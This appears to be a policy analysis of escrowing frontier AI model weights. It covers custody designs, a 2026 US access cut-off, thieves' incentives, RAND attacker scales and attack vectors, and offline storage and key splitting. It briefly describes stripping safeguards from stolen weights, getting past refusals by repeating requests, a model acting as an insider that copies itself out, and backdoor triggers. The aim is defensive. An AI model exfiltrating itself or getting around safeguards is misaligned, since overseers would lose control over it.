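# Escrowed frontier AI model weights as a target for theft

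## What weight escrow is and why states might want it

In weight escrow, a third party holds a copy of an AI model's weights and releases the copy, or access to the model, under agreed conditions. Companies have long used similar arrangements for ordinary software. Governments have reason to consider escrow because most of them depend on a few American and Chinese developers for frontier models, which are models at or near the highest capability at the time. In June 2026, an American order cut off users everywhere from two such models within about a day.

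A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. The developer starts with an enormous set of values and feeds the model text, code and images, and a program changes the values slightly after each batch to improve the outputs. The final values are saved in a file. A fairly short program uses the file to turn a user's question into an answer, but nearly everything the model can do is stored in the weights.

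The leading American developers do not publish the size of their models, so the best guide is a large open model. The Chinese company Moonshot AI presented one, Kimi K3, in July 2026. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), a study of what the June order means for states without a frontier developer, gives its size as 2.8 trillion parameters (for present purposes, weights). They would take up about 2.8 terabytes at one byte per weight, or 5.6 terabytes at two. Either would fit on one or two drives small enough for a coat pocket.

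Anyone with a copy of the weights file has the same model as the developer, since the numbers are identical. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, describes weights as the end product of the whole investment in computing, data and engineering, which for a frontier model runs to hundreds of millions of dollars.

A state that has the weights still needs the hardware to run them. For a model to answer at a useful speed, its weights must sit in the fast memory of specialised chips, each of which holds a few hundred gigabytes at most. Moonshot recommends groups of 64 or more chips for Kimi K3. A government that wanted to serve its ministries, hospitals and banks would need many such groups.

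### The parties, and an oddity of the asset

*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) describes an escrow as an arrangement in which an independent third party holds assets for two or more contracting parties. In weight escrow, the depositor is the developer or its government, and the custodian is the body that holds the deposit. The agreement entitles a beneficiary state to access if its normal supply stops. Release is the step in which the custodian gives that access, either by handing over usable weights or by opening a service. Most of the hard bargaining would be over the conditions for release: who decides that a cut-off has happened, how long it must last, and whether the depositor may object.

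*Demonstrating Restraint* considers the United States placing money or chips beyond its own reach as a pledge of good behaviour. One risk it raises is that a United States with powerful AI could steal them back. A state that deposits model weights gives up nothing comparable, because it keeps the original and goes on using it. The deposit therefore works only as insurance for the beneficiaries, not as a pledge. A depositor that regretted the bargain could block the release or wreck the copy without needing to steal the weights back.

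### Three forms of escrow

The simplest form of weight escrow is a sealed deposit. The depositor encrypts the weights and hands them over, the custodian stores them offline, and nobody runs the model until a release. Storage costs little, but the beneficiary needs chips to run the model and engineers who can get an unfamiliar system working, so the deposit has to include the serving software and its documentation. A deposit also loses value if nobody refreshes it. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that better algorithms alone halve the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, so others can soon build an equivalent model cheaply.

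Release from a sealed deposit is also irreversible. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what a developer can do while it hosts a model: monitor and limit use, revoke access, update safeguards, and withdraw the model. Once someone has downloaded the weights, the developer can do none of these things to that copy. The paper is about open publication, but a government that received weights from a custodian would also be free of these controls.

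In the second form of escrow, the depositor gives the custodian only the decryption keys. The encrypted file sits elsewhere, perhaps in data centres in the beneficiary states. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes the closest design in the literature, "model locking", in which AI chips encrypt the weights during training and the model is unusable outside authorised environments unless an oversight body grants a key. That body withholds keys to prevent a deployment, whereas an escrow custodian would have to hand over the key when a beneficiary loses access. A thief would have to steal the file and the key from separate places, and from more than two if the custodian splits the key among several holders. But the encrypted file must already be somewhere the depositor cannot withdraw it, or the beneficiary could receive a key with no file to decrypt.

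Under live custody, the custodian runs the model on its own hardware and sends users the model's answers but not the weights. A beneficiary does not need its own large stock of chips, and the custodian can monitor and stop misuse. But the custodian must operate a data centre that can serve a frontier model, and the weights must be in use there every day on machines that take requests from outside.

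*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes a small trial in which OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software, worked with the developer Anthropic and the British government's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute. They placed an Anthropic model and the institute's biology questions in a secure enclave, a protected computing environment, so Anthropic could not read the questions and the institute could not read the weights. Once the model and questions were in place, the evaluation took under two hours. The trial shows that a company and a government can share control over a running model, at least when both want to and the job is a single set of test questions. Serving a dozen countries through a dispute with the depositor would be much harder.

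### The cut-off of June 2026

European officials were discussing a technology "kill switch" before anyone had used one. In February 2026, Chavez pointed out in *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft* that the White House was offering partners "sovereign AI" built on American technology without guaranteeing uninterrupted access. Export licensing and policy changes could still interrupt the supply.

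On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of partners working on cyber defence. At 5:21 pm Eastern time that Friday, 12 June, it received a US government order. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order suspended access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled the models for all customers. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed the order came from the Commerce Department.

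Woodward and Rogoyski explain that the letter required a licence for any export, re-export or in-country transfer of the models to a foreign person. According to legal commentators, Washington had never before used export controls to stop people from using a model that a company runs for them. Earlier controls had covered chips or transfers of weights. Allies were not exempt. According to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), the European Union had just negotiated for weeks to get an offer of access to Mythos, and it lost the offer within days.

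The government cited national security for the order, which was prompted by Amazon researchers' report of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic responded in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that much weaker models could find the same software flaws, but it still trained a new filter against the technique. On 26 June the government let Mythos 5 return to a set of US organisations. On 30 June, 18 days after the order, it lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 came back worldwide the next day.

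The Group of Seven met at Evian in France from 15 to 17 June. At the opening dinner, delegates raised with the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, the idea of exempting a limited number of "trusted partners" from the ban. One diplomat said that these could be countries or companies, according to Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026). President Macron of France then led talks on the idea with the other leaders and the heads of AI companies, as Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026) reported. The summit ended with a pledge of closer coordination on AI, but the scheme was still under discussion, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026). No final version has become public since.

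The Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access again, as Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) noted the day after Fable 5 returned. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to Britain's AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. Anthropic had already limited its next model, Mythos 5.1, to American organisations, according to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. By 11 October Washington had dropped that request too, according to a Telegraph report carried in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Both restrictions were short, but they began and ended at Washington's discretion, which a beneficiary state would want escrow to limit.

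Escrow would probably have helped less in June than one might hope. Fable 5 was three days old when the order arrived, so the deposit would have had to come before the launch. Eighteen days is little time to receive sealed weights and get them running, and only live custody, or encrypted files already stored beside idle chips, would have been fast enough. Because the letter covered re-exports, a custodian abroad that released the weights would apparently have broken American law, unless Washington had consented to the release when it approved the deposit.

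Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model and differ in their safeguards, some of which are separate programs that screen requests. A state with the raw weights could have left those programs out and had something close to Mythos, including the hacking ability that Washington was trying to keep from foreigners. A depositor therefore has real security reasons to resist escrow, which makes more sense as protection against a long cut-off than against an interruption like the one in June.

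### What others have proposed and built

The most concrete plan for dividing control of frontier weights among states is "Intelsat for AGI", in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). Forethought, a research organisation, imagines a joint project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful human work more cheaply than people can. The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Each would hold part of the encrypted weights, and two-thirds of them would have to agree before the weights could be decrypted. This is meant to stop the United States from taking the finished system for itself.

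Any six founders could thus decrypt the model, even without the United States. Under the same plan, however, releasing weights is a major decision that needs two-thirds of all votes, and the United States holds 52 per cent, so the others could not authorise a release without it. They would still be able to open the file over American objections. Forethought calls the note work in progress and proposes splitting the weights only "if technically feasible", so it would be unfair to press the details, but any real escrow would have to settle which of the two rules governs.

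The name comes from Intelsat, the body that built the first global system of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) recounts that the United States, far ahead in the technology, chose in the 1960s to share ownership with its allies. It began with 60.1 per cent of the votes, but important decisions also required some allied votes. It shared because it wanted a political victory over the Soviet Union, and a jointly owned system with worldwide coverage served that aim better than an American monopoly. With satellite navigation, by contrast, the United States kept the ability to deny others the GPS signal, and Europe, despite decades of alliance, paid for its own system, Galileo. Woodward and Rogoyski expect the same duplication in AI if assurances stay weak. The best argument for escrow from a depositor's point of view is that it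 might lose less by giving a credible guarantee than by facing many rival programmes.

States have other ways to protect themselves. AMC Insights (2026), from Uppsala University, favours a partnership in which a few countries pool electricity, chips, data and talent, develop frontier models together and guarantee members access. Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to store open weights at home, with enough chips to run them, at a cost of tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. Nobody can revoke such a copy, but the model may not be capable enough. In a joint British and American assessment in July 2026, the open-weight model Kimi K3 achieved the most serious kind of software break-in on none of 41 test tasks, while the most capable closed models did so on an average of about twenty. Escrow is attractive to the extent that open models remain behind closed ones.

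Commercial escrow is older and has a more modest aim. A customer that relies on a supplier's program has the supplier deposit the source code with an escrow agent, who releases it if the supplier goes bankrupt or abandons the product. Careful customers also pay the agent to check that the deposited code builds and runs. Some agents now accept AI models on similar terms, holding both the weights and the surrounding software. These contracts protect customers if a supplier fails, but offer much less protection if a government forbids the release, particularly when the agent is subject to the same courts as the supplier.

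In April 2025, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, promised that the company would keep backup copies of its code in a secure repository in Switzerland and give European partners the legal right to use them if Microsoft ever had to suspend its services in Europe. This came closer to addressing the political problem, but it covered only Microsoft's own software and did not make a group of states the custodian.

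No multilateral escrow of frontier weights is publicly known to exist. Whether states should create one depends on how much security a custodian would need to keep in one place the files that the most capable intelligence services would most want; whether a body that answers to many governments, and hires from all of them, could reach that level; and whether dangerous models would then spread more or less than if the weights had stayed with their developers. An additional copy gives thieves another target, but a guaranteed supply might also remove some states' reasons to steal a model or build their own. The international nuclear fuel bank in Kazakhstan is based on the same reasoning about guaranteed supply.

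## What thieves would gain, who they would be, and what security level that demands

A thief who copies a frontier model's weights avoids the whole cost of training it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), a study whose scales later security frameworks have adopted, lists only two things the thief would still need: computing power to run the model, and the architecture, which is the arrangement of calculations that the weights fit into. The architecture is hard to keep secret because many employees need to know it, and any of them could leave with it memorized. An expert might also infer it from the weights.

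An escrow would spare the thief that trouble, because whoever steals a usable deposit also gets the serving software and documentation stored with it.

### What a stolen copy is worth

A thief can run the model on private machines, where the developer cannot monitor or ban users, and can undo the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that anyone with the weights can retrain the model on harmful examples or delete the code meant to block misuse. Sometimes a thief would not need to change the model to get past its refusals. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), the open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, and the testers got round this by repeating the request a few times.

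A stolen copy would also help the thief attack the original. Bengio and colleagues note that attackers may be able to use open-weight models to find weaknesses in similar closed ones, which is harder to do through a monitored service. A thief with the exact weights of a model that thousands of companies rely on could search in private for inputs that make it misbehave, then use those inputs against the companies.

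*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), adds that weights can reveal some of the methods used to make them. Most of the know-how remains in the developer's code and documents and in its researchers' heads. According to the study, a stolen model works at once, but a stolen training method can improve every model the thief builds afterwards. For example, a thief who had stolen the technique of training models on human feedback before its publication would have gained no model to run, but could have made each of their own models more useful.

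The thief also gets no chips and no later models. The shortage of chips would probably matter less to a thief than to a beneficiary, since an intelligence service may be content to run a few copies for its own hackers.

Nobody can recall a stolen copy. The theft leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice for a long time, and the thief can duplicate the file and run it without contacting the developer. A public website can remove a leaked model. Bengio and colleagues consider removal a significant barrier to casual misuse, but a determined person will already have saved the file. A state that stole a model for its own use would not post it anywhere, though a second thief might steal the state's copy.

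### How long the advantage lasts

A thief's advantage fades as other models catch up. A stolen model is worth little once anyone can download an equally capable one, so the best available measure of how long the advantage lasts is how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier. RAND likewise sees no value in guarding particular copies of a model that is already public.

Estimates of how far open-weight models lagged the closed frontier in 2026 run from about three months to about ten. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind on 3 December, and Amazon's new open model, Ergo, 177 days behind. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into one index, found an average lag of four months between January and May. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) estimated a lag of about eight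 months for DeepSeek V4 Pro in the spring.

Some of this spread comes from the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of four to six months where the questions are public and eight to ten months where they are private. Developers can tune a model to public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the longer figure is probably the better estimate of how far open models lag on unfamiliar work.

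For a state thief, a model's hacking ability may matter more than its general ability. AISI found in July that the best open models trailed closed ones by four to seven months at hacking, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported a similar gap for GLM-5.3, a newer Chinese model.

The lag can also change abruptly, and by different amounts for different skills. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that American policymakers had taken comfort in a lead of six to twelve months until Kimi K3 appeared in July. It finished ahead of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, in a popular ranking of text models. But it fell far short of the newest closed models at breaking into software, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).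 An open model can therefore match a closed one in conversation but lack the hacking skill that makes theft of the closed one dangerous.

A reasonable central guess is that a newly released model would keep its value to a thief for six months. A custodian that received the weights before launch would have to guard them for longer. This guess depends on Chinese and other developers continuing to publish their best models, which they could stop doing at any time.

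Six months is long enough to do lasting harm. AISI treats the lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to repair their systems before attackers have an equally capable model without safeguards. A theft would take that time away. The thief could also keep access for years to any networks it broke into during those months, since RAND reports that most advanced intrusions go undiscovered for years.

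### RAND's scales of attackers and defences

RAND sorts attackers into five categories of operational capacity (OC), based on the resources they can put into a single operation. Each category has a matching security level (SL), the protection a system would need against attackers in that category. RAND drew up both scales after interviewing about 30 experts from governments, the security industry and AI companies.

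| Attacker | People and time | Budget | Examples | Matching defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited skills, several days | $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers | SL1: ordinary commercial security |
| OC2 | One capable person, several weeks | $10,000 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | SL2: best industry practice throughout |
| OC3 | Ten experienced people, several months; or an insider | $1 million | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled staff | SL3: few people with access, two independent layers of defence |
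| OC4 | 100 people skilled in hacking, spying and physical operations, a year | $10 million | Routine operations by intelligence agencies | SL4: limits built into hardware, four independent layers |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years | $1 billion | Top priorities of the most capable states | SL5: a completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

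RAND makes weaker claims about the higher security levels, which rest on informed judgements that nobody has been able to test. It says an SL3 system can "likely" stop crime syndicates and insiders, but only that an SL5 system could plausibly stop most OC5 operations. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed sharply about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 attacker.

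RAND also lists 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting closer to the weights, in nine families.

| Family | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Exploiting flaws unknown to the software's maker |
| Compromising credentials | 4 | Deceiving staff, cracking passwords |
| Undermining access control | 4 | Back doors hidden in security products |
| Bypassing the main defences | 3 | Wrong settings, less secure extra copies |
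| Attacks specific to AI | 5 | Rebuilding a model from its answers |
| Reaching guarded data or networks | 3 | Wiretaps, reading stray electronic signals |
| Physical access | 7 | Planted devices, armed break-in, military takeover |
| Supply chain | 3 | Tampering with equipment or outside code |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribery, extortion, getting an agent hired |

Most of the 38 attack methods have worked in practice, and some are cheap. A $180 USB cable, for example, can give an attacker full remote control of a computer. Eight of the methods are probably too difficult for attackers below OC4, so a company that prepares only for criminals may never have considered them. Strong defenses against one family of attacks do not make up for weak defenses against another, so secure software will not protect the weights if a bribed guard lets a thief reach them.

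The less secure extra copy in the list fairly describes a badly run escrow. A thief will rob whichever holder of the weights is easiest to rob, so a custodian weaker than the developer makes the model less secure, however well the developer guards its own copy. Likewise, if the developer is at SL3, a custodian at SL5 cannot keep the model from a state that robs the developer instead. Matching the developer's security would therefore be roughly enough if each model had a separate custodian.

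*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest description of the strongest attacker. It is a first draft by a task force that includes security engineers from the leading AI companies. The task force keeps RAND's figures of about 1,000 experts, years of work and up to $1 billion, along with state infrastructure and access built up over decades. It mainly considers a developer close to automating AI research, and expects rival states to want such a model or, failing that, to stop others from having it. It also counts the model as a possible insider that might sabotage work or try to copy itself out. That danger would apply to live custody but not to a sealed deposit, since nobody runs the deposited model.

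AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) describes how such an operation might run. Hackers probe the digital defences while recruiters look for agents at every rank of the staff. A logistics team tries to tamper with hardware before delivery, and specialists study the building's power use and electromagnetic emissions. If this fails, the attacker may try to break in by force. The main difficulty for a custodian is that these efforts go on at the same time for years, and a small success in one can help the others.

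### What AI has done to the categories

RAND's scale is based on what attackers could do in 2024 with a given number of people, weeks and dollars, and RAND warned that the feasibility of some attacks could change substantially. AI can now do part of the work that those attacks required of people. In April 2026, AISI found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen.

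Older models can already do some of a skilled attacker's work for much less money. One AISI exercise simulates a company network of about 20 machines, which an attacker must get through in 32 steps. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. A long attempt by Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 cost roughly $85, and one by the open-weight GLM-5.2 cost about $46. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to the eleventh step and then stalled. No defenders were watching the network, so the results are weak evidence of how these models would do against a well-guarded custodian.

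Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of the group's findings, reports a more worrying result from October. In a test, GLM-5.3 took security fixes that the makers of the Firefox browser had published but not yet delivered to users, and turned them into working attacks on six releases. Each cost about $1,000, which is the entire budget of an OC1 attacker.

Software attacks therefore take less skill and fewer people than before, and one competent person may now be able to carry out some that needed an OC3 team in 2024. Other kinds of attack have changed less. Somebody still has to bribe the guard, get an agent hired or intercept a shipment of equipment, and only a state can give its agents legal cover, so a criminal gang with good AI is still not an OC5 attacker. The greater change may be among middle-ranking states, whose main obstacle to OC4 operations was probably a shortage of trained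 hackers.

Defenders can use the same models to find and repair flaws, and a custodian with very little software exposed would have less to repair than most. But the custodian should still treat RAND's budgets as overestimates of what an attack now costs. One theft could also make another easier, because a thief who stole a model with Mythos's hacking ability could use it against the custodian's remaining defences or against the developer of the next model.

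### Why pooling raises the required level

Matching its depositors' security is not enough for a custodian that holds several developers' models. Even the most capable states reserve OC5 operations for a handful of top-priority targets. If five developers guard their models separately, some of them may never face such an operation. A single repository with all five models would be an obvious candidate for each of those states.

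Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that an intelligence service values each of five developers' models at $300 million, and that a serious operation against any one developer would cost $500 million. The service would leave all five alone. If one repository held all five models and an operation against it also cost $500 million, the service could gain up to $1.5 billion. The gain would be smaller in practice because models of the same generation do mostly the same things. But even if each model after the first added only a fifth as much value, the total would be $540 million, which is still more than the operation would cost.

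The need to refresh the deposits increases the risk, because a thief with undetected access at the custodian would receive each new generation of models as it arrived. The six-month limit on a stolen model's value would then hardly matter. Undetected access at a developer would have the same effect, but only for that developer's models.

Pooling also increases the number of potential thieves. An American company's weights interest mainly the rivals of the United States, but a pool of American and Chinese models would interest the intelligence services of both countries. The beneficiaries would also have a motive, because holding their own copy would be more reliable than depending on a custodian to grant access. Even a friendly government might well steal a model that it was already entitled to use in an emergency.

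More thieves mean more attempts, which matters even if each attempt is likely to fail. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a 1 per cent chance each time, 20 attempts give an 18 per cent chance of a theft and 100 attempts give 63 per cent. RAND's feasibility scores also describe single operations, and RAND points out that the total risk is higher when many are likely. The leading states can carry out more than 100 OC4 operations a year, though they have many other targets. An SL4 system is only expected to stop "most" of these operations, so it could still be a poor place for a pool that many of these states want.

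A pool of current frontier models therefore needs SL5, even if none of its depositors would have needed it alone. Placing each developer's model with a separate custodian in a different location could avoid some of this extra security, but would lose the savings of building one very secure site.

### Sabotage, and the depositor as an attacker

RAND's two scales cover only theft and copying. An escrow can also fail its beneficiaries if someone destroys the deposit or alters it so that it no longer works. Thiergart and colleagues therefore set three aims: confidentiality (nobody else gets the weights), integrity (nobody changes them) and availability (they are there when needed). They note that even the rules for constructing a secure building depend on whether the owner fears only theft or also sabotage.

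Sabotage would attract some attackers who aren't interested in theft. A state at war with a beneficiary might be content to wreck the deposit without reading it. It could burn the building, destroy the decryption keys or, more subtly, change some of the weights so that the model fails at certain tasks. With a sealed deposit, the damage might go unnoticed until a release, when it would be too late to ask for another copy.

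Measures against theft can make sabotage easier. Keeping few copies gives a thief fewer opportunities but leaves a saboteur less to destroy. RAND's SL5 measures ban any means of recovering a lost key and put security well ahead of keeping a service running. That suits a company protecting its secrets, but an escrow exists to make a model available in a crisis, so the custodian would have to depart from RAND's measures on these points or limit the harm some other way.

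The depositor is the most awkward potential saboteur, since it may have a strong reason to stop a release. A related danger is that a powerful United States takes its pledged money or chips back by force. *Demonstrating Restraint* suggests a partial remedy, which is for the custodian to destroy the assets as soon as it notices the United States attacking a rival. The United States would then have to strike the rival and the custodian at the same moment, which is harder than striking the rival alone.

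That remedy does not work for weight escrow, because destroying the deposit would give a hostile depositor what it wanted. The equivalent threat would be to release the weights to the beneficiaries as soon as anyone attacked the custodian. This might deter the depositor, but a false alarm could spread a frontier model to a dozen governments, and a beneficiary impatient for its copy would have a reason to fake an attack. The custodian would need to be very sure an attack was real before releasing the weights, at a time when the evidence would be confused.

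Force may not be necessary, because the depositor prepared the file and the serving software and could hand over something faulty from the start. If the depositor is the United States, it also has one of the world's most capable intelligence services, and American companies may have supplied much of the custodian's equipment. The custodian must therefore treat at least one party it works with as a possible OC5 attacker.

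The choice of host country matters for the same reason. RAND's analysis mostly assumes a foreign thief working in secret, but it warns that organisations will find weights much harder to protect in countries whose intelligence services have a history of using state power for domestic operations. Any host country, whether or not it was also a depositor, could send police with a court order for the weights, so the beneficiaries would need to trust the host about as much as they trust the custodian.

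### Whether a lower level could be enough

Sella Nevo, who led the 2024 RAND study, thinks an important AI project needs SL5 only if it is so strategic that keeping out states' top-priority operations is critical. AI Frontiers, the source for this view, first reported it differently and then issued a clarification. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues similarly expect an organisation to choose different levels for different assets. An escrow could therefore consider what it can protect when choosing what to hold.

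Developers could deposit each model only when its successor appears. By then, open-weight models may have nearly caught up. A state probably wouldn't spend $1 billion and several years stealing something close to what it can download, and SL4 should stop most of its cheaper attempts. Once an open model fully matches the deposited one, SL3 would be enough, since the remaining thieves would mostly be criminals and commercial rivals.

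A deposit worth little to a thief is usually worth little to a beneficiary as well. The cut-off of June 2026, for example, affected only the two newest models, so a deposit of the older Opus 4.8 would have replaced nothing that users had lost. By mid-July, Kimi K3 had passed Opus 4.8 in the text ranking, and Axios reported that Kimi K3's weights were due for release on 27 July. By that ranking, a thief who took Opus 4.8 in mid-June would have been ahead of openly available models for about six weeks. A beneficiary that received it in a longer cut-off would soon have had a free alternative.

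A hospital or tax office that has built and tested its systems around one model may need that very model, because moving to another, even an equally good one, could take months. Keeping access to that model is worth a lot to such an organisation but almost nothing to a spy. Escrowing older models is therefore modestly useful, especially if a cut-off covered a developer's whole range.

The custodian should wait to lower the security level until open models match the deposit in each dangerous skill, rather than rely on age alone. Open models trailed by six or seven months at hacking in October, while the best of them was only about three months behind on general benchmarks in December. AISI also warns that its measured lag does not predict how soon open models will repeat April's jumps. Even after open models catch up, the old weights could contain methods that the developer still uses. Brass-Gershovich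 and colleagues note that some innovations lose their advantage within weeks and others may keep it for years.

The developer could also deposit a less dangerous model. A thief can remove safeguards added after training, so the developer would have to leave dangerous material out of the training data. Bengio and colleagues report that this can be ten times as effective at preventing harmful retraining as defences added later, though it may also remove some useful abilities. The developer would have to train a separate model, at great expense, and it might lack the cyber skills that beneficiaries wanted for their own defence.

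A mixed arrangement looks more practical, with the newest models at SL5 and older ones moving to lower levels as open models overtake them. Fewer models would need the most expensive protection, though the newest would still need SL5. Models at the lowest level may not need a custodian at all. If the depositor no longer minds much who has the old weights, it could give each beneficiary a copy, so that neither the depositor nor a saboteur could destroy them all at once.

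## Storing weights sealed and offline

In a sealed deposit, the frontier model's weights are encrypted, so the custodian's main task is to guard the key. The encrypted weights fill several terabytes, but the key is only 256 bits long, short enough to write on a card. Nobody can use the file without the key, so the custodian can keep several copies of the file in different places to protect against fire and sabotage, and reserve the greatest secrecy for the key.

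The weights are vulnerable when somebody has to read them, which happens when the developer encrypts them, when the custodian checks that the deposit works, and after a release from escrow.

### From the developer to the vault

The procedure begins inside the developer's weight enclave, an isolated part of the data centre and the only place where Thiergart and colleagues would allow a protected model to run. A program there generates a random key and encrypts the weights together with the serving software and documentation. It also computes a hash of the encrypted file, a short number that would change if anything in the file changed. The enclave already held readable weights, so the procedure adds only the key to what a thief could steal.

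The developer then splits the key into shares, hands one to each of several holders in person, and erases the whole key. Having the key for an hour gives the developer no new power, since it already has the weights. But a forgotten copy of the key would open every copy of the deposit. The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues calls for two authorised people to approve sensitive operations on weights and keys. One suggested way to enforce this is to give each person only part of the secret needed for the operation.

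The encrypted file travels on drives. The draft standard caps the speed of network transfers out of an enclave so that sending the weights that way would take impractically long, and it requires encrypted physical media for larger transfers. If a courier loses the drives, whoever finds them cannot read the weights, as long as the key shares travel separately.

The custodian has to treat arriving drives as a possible attack. Thiergart and colleagues want all outside data held in a separate staging area until it passes screening. But nobody can screen an encrypted file, so the custodian would find malicious code hidden in the serving software only after decrypting it, if at all.

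Storage is mostly routine. Drives decay, so every few months staff recompute the file's hash, compare it with the value recorded at deposit, and copy the file to fresh drives. The holders can check their shares the same way, and none of this requires the key. Each beneficiary should have its own record of the hash. Otherwise, someone who altered the file at the custodian could also alter the record to match.

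When the developer releases a new model, the parties repeat the procedure with a new key. The custodian should keep the old deposit until the new one has passed its tests, or a depositor could replace a good copy with a useless one. It can then shred the old drives, but it cannot know whether somebody copied them earlier. Destroying the key also makes any such copies unreadable. If any three of five holders can rebuild the key, three of them must erase their shares to make it unrecoverable. Nobody can prove that they have erased a share, so three holders who secretly kept theirs could still decrypt a stolen copy.

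The table shows where the weights and the key can be read at each step.

| Step | Readable weights | Whole key |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption and splitting of the key | Developer's enclave | Developer's enclave |
| Verification run | Developer's enclave and the test machine | Test machine |
| Transport | Developer only | Nowhere |
| Storage and periodic checks | Developer only | Nowhere |
| Replacement by a new model | As for a first deposit | As for a first deposit |
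| Destruction of the old deposit | Developer, if it keeps the old model | Nowhere |
| Release | Developer and each beneficiary that receives the weights | Each machine that decrypts them |

### Checking that the deposit is the real model

A matching hash shows that nobody has changed the file, but not what the file originally contained. A depositor that wanted the escrow to fail could encrypt an older model or random numbers, and the hash would match for years.

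One way to check that the deposit contains the real model is to decrypt it once and run it. Beforehand, the beneficiaries would ask the developer's ordinary service unpublished questions and record the answers. The real model should assign a high probability to each successive word of those answers more consistently than a different model would.

This run can be slow, so it needs far fewer chips than a working service. One machine can read the weights from its drives one layer at a time (the layers are successive stages of the model's calculation) and process a large batch of recorded answers at each layer. At 10 gigabytes a second, a single pass through a 5.6-terabyte file takes a little over nine minutes and gives the model's predictions for every word in the batch. The run would not show whether the serving software works at full scale, nor would it detect a model trained to behave normally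 until a secret trigger appears.

Both possible locations for the run carry risks. The developer's enclave already contains readable weights, so a run there doesn't create a new target for theft, but the developer controls the building and could show the inspectors one model and seal another. Using the custodian's building prevents that substitution but creates, for a day, a second place where a thief could find the weights. Chips that encrypt their data offer only partial protection. *CloakLM* (2026), a proposal for hiding weights in chip memory, warns that someone with physical access to such chips can still recover the weights from memory.

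The custodian's best option is probably to bring its own machine into the developer's enclave and run the model there from the drives that will go to the vault. If it does this before the developer erases the key, nobody has to rebuild the key for the test. The machine's storage should never leave the enclave intact.

Researchers have also looked for ways to check a model without handling its weights. In *SVIP* (2024), a company that runs a model for customers must return extra numbers with each answer, which depend on the model's internal state and on a secret held by the customer. A company that had secretly substituted a cheaper model would struggle to fake these numbers. It could learn to fake them after enough questions under one secret, so the scheme changes the secret after a set number of questions. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026)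 samples random paths through the calculation behind an answer. One of its language model tests used 22 prompts of at most ten tokens (word fragments) on Llama-2-7B, which is about 400 times smaller than Kimi K3.

If either method matured, a developer could prove from inside its own enclave that it was running the right model, without showing the custodian the weights. The custodian would still have to make sure that the developer then encrypted the same file.

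Until then, the custodian could do fewer verification runs by waiting until the developer has encrypted each file and then choosing at random whether to test it. If it tests one deposit in three, a developer that hands over three fakes has about a 70 per cent chance of being caught. But most deposits would sit in the vault without anyone ever having run them.

### Splitting the key

Adi Shamir, an Israeli cryptographer, published the standard method of threshold key sharing in 1979. It relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line and three points determine a parabola.

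To let any three of five holders rebuild a key *s*, whoever splits the key picks two random numbers, *a* and *b*, and forms the curve *f*(*x*) = *s* + *ax* + *bx*². All arithmetic is modulo a prime larger than any possible key, which means keeping only the remainder after division by that prime. Holder 1 receives *f*(1), holder 2 receives *f*(2), and so on up to holder 5. The key is *f*(0), which nobody receives. For a threshold of *k* holders, the curve has *k* − 1 random numbers instead of two.

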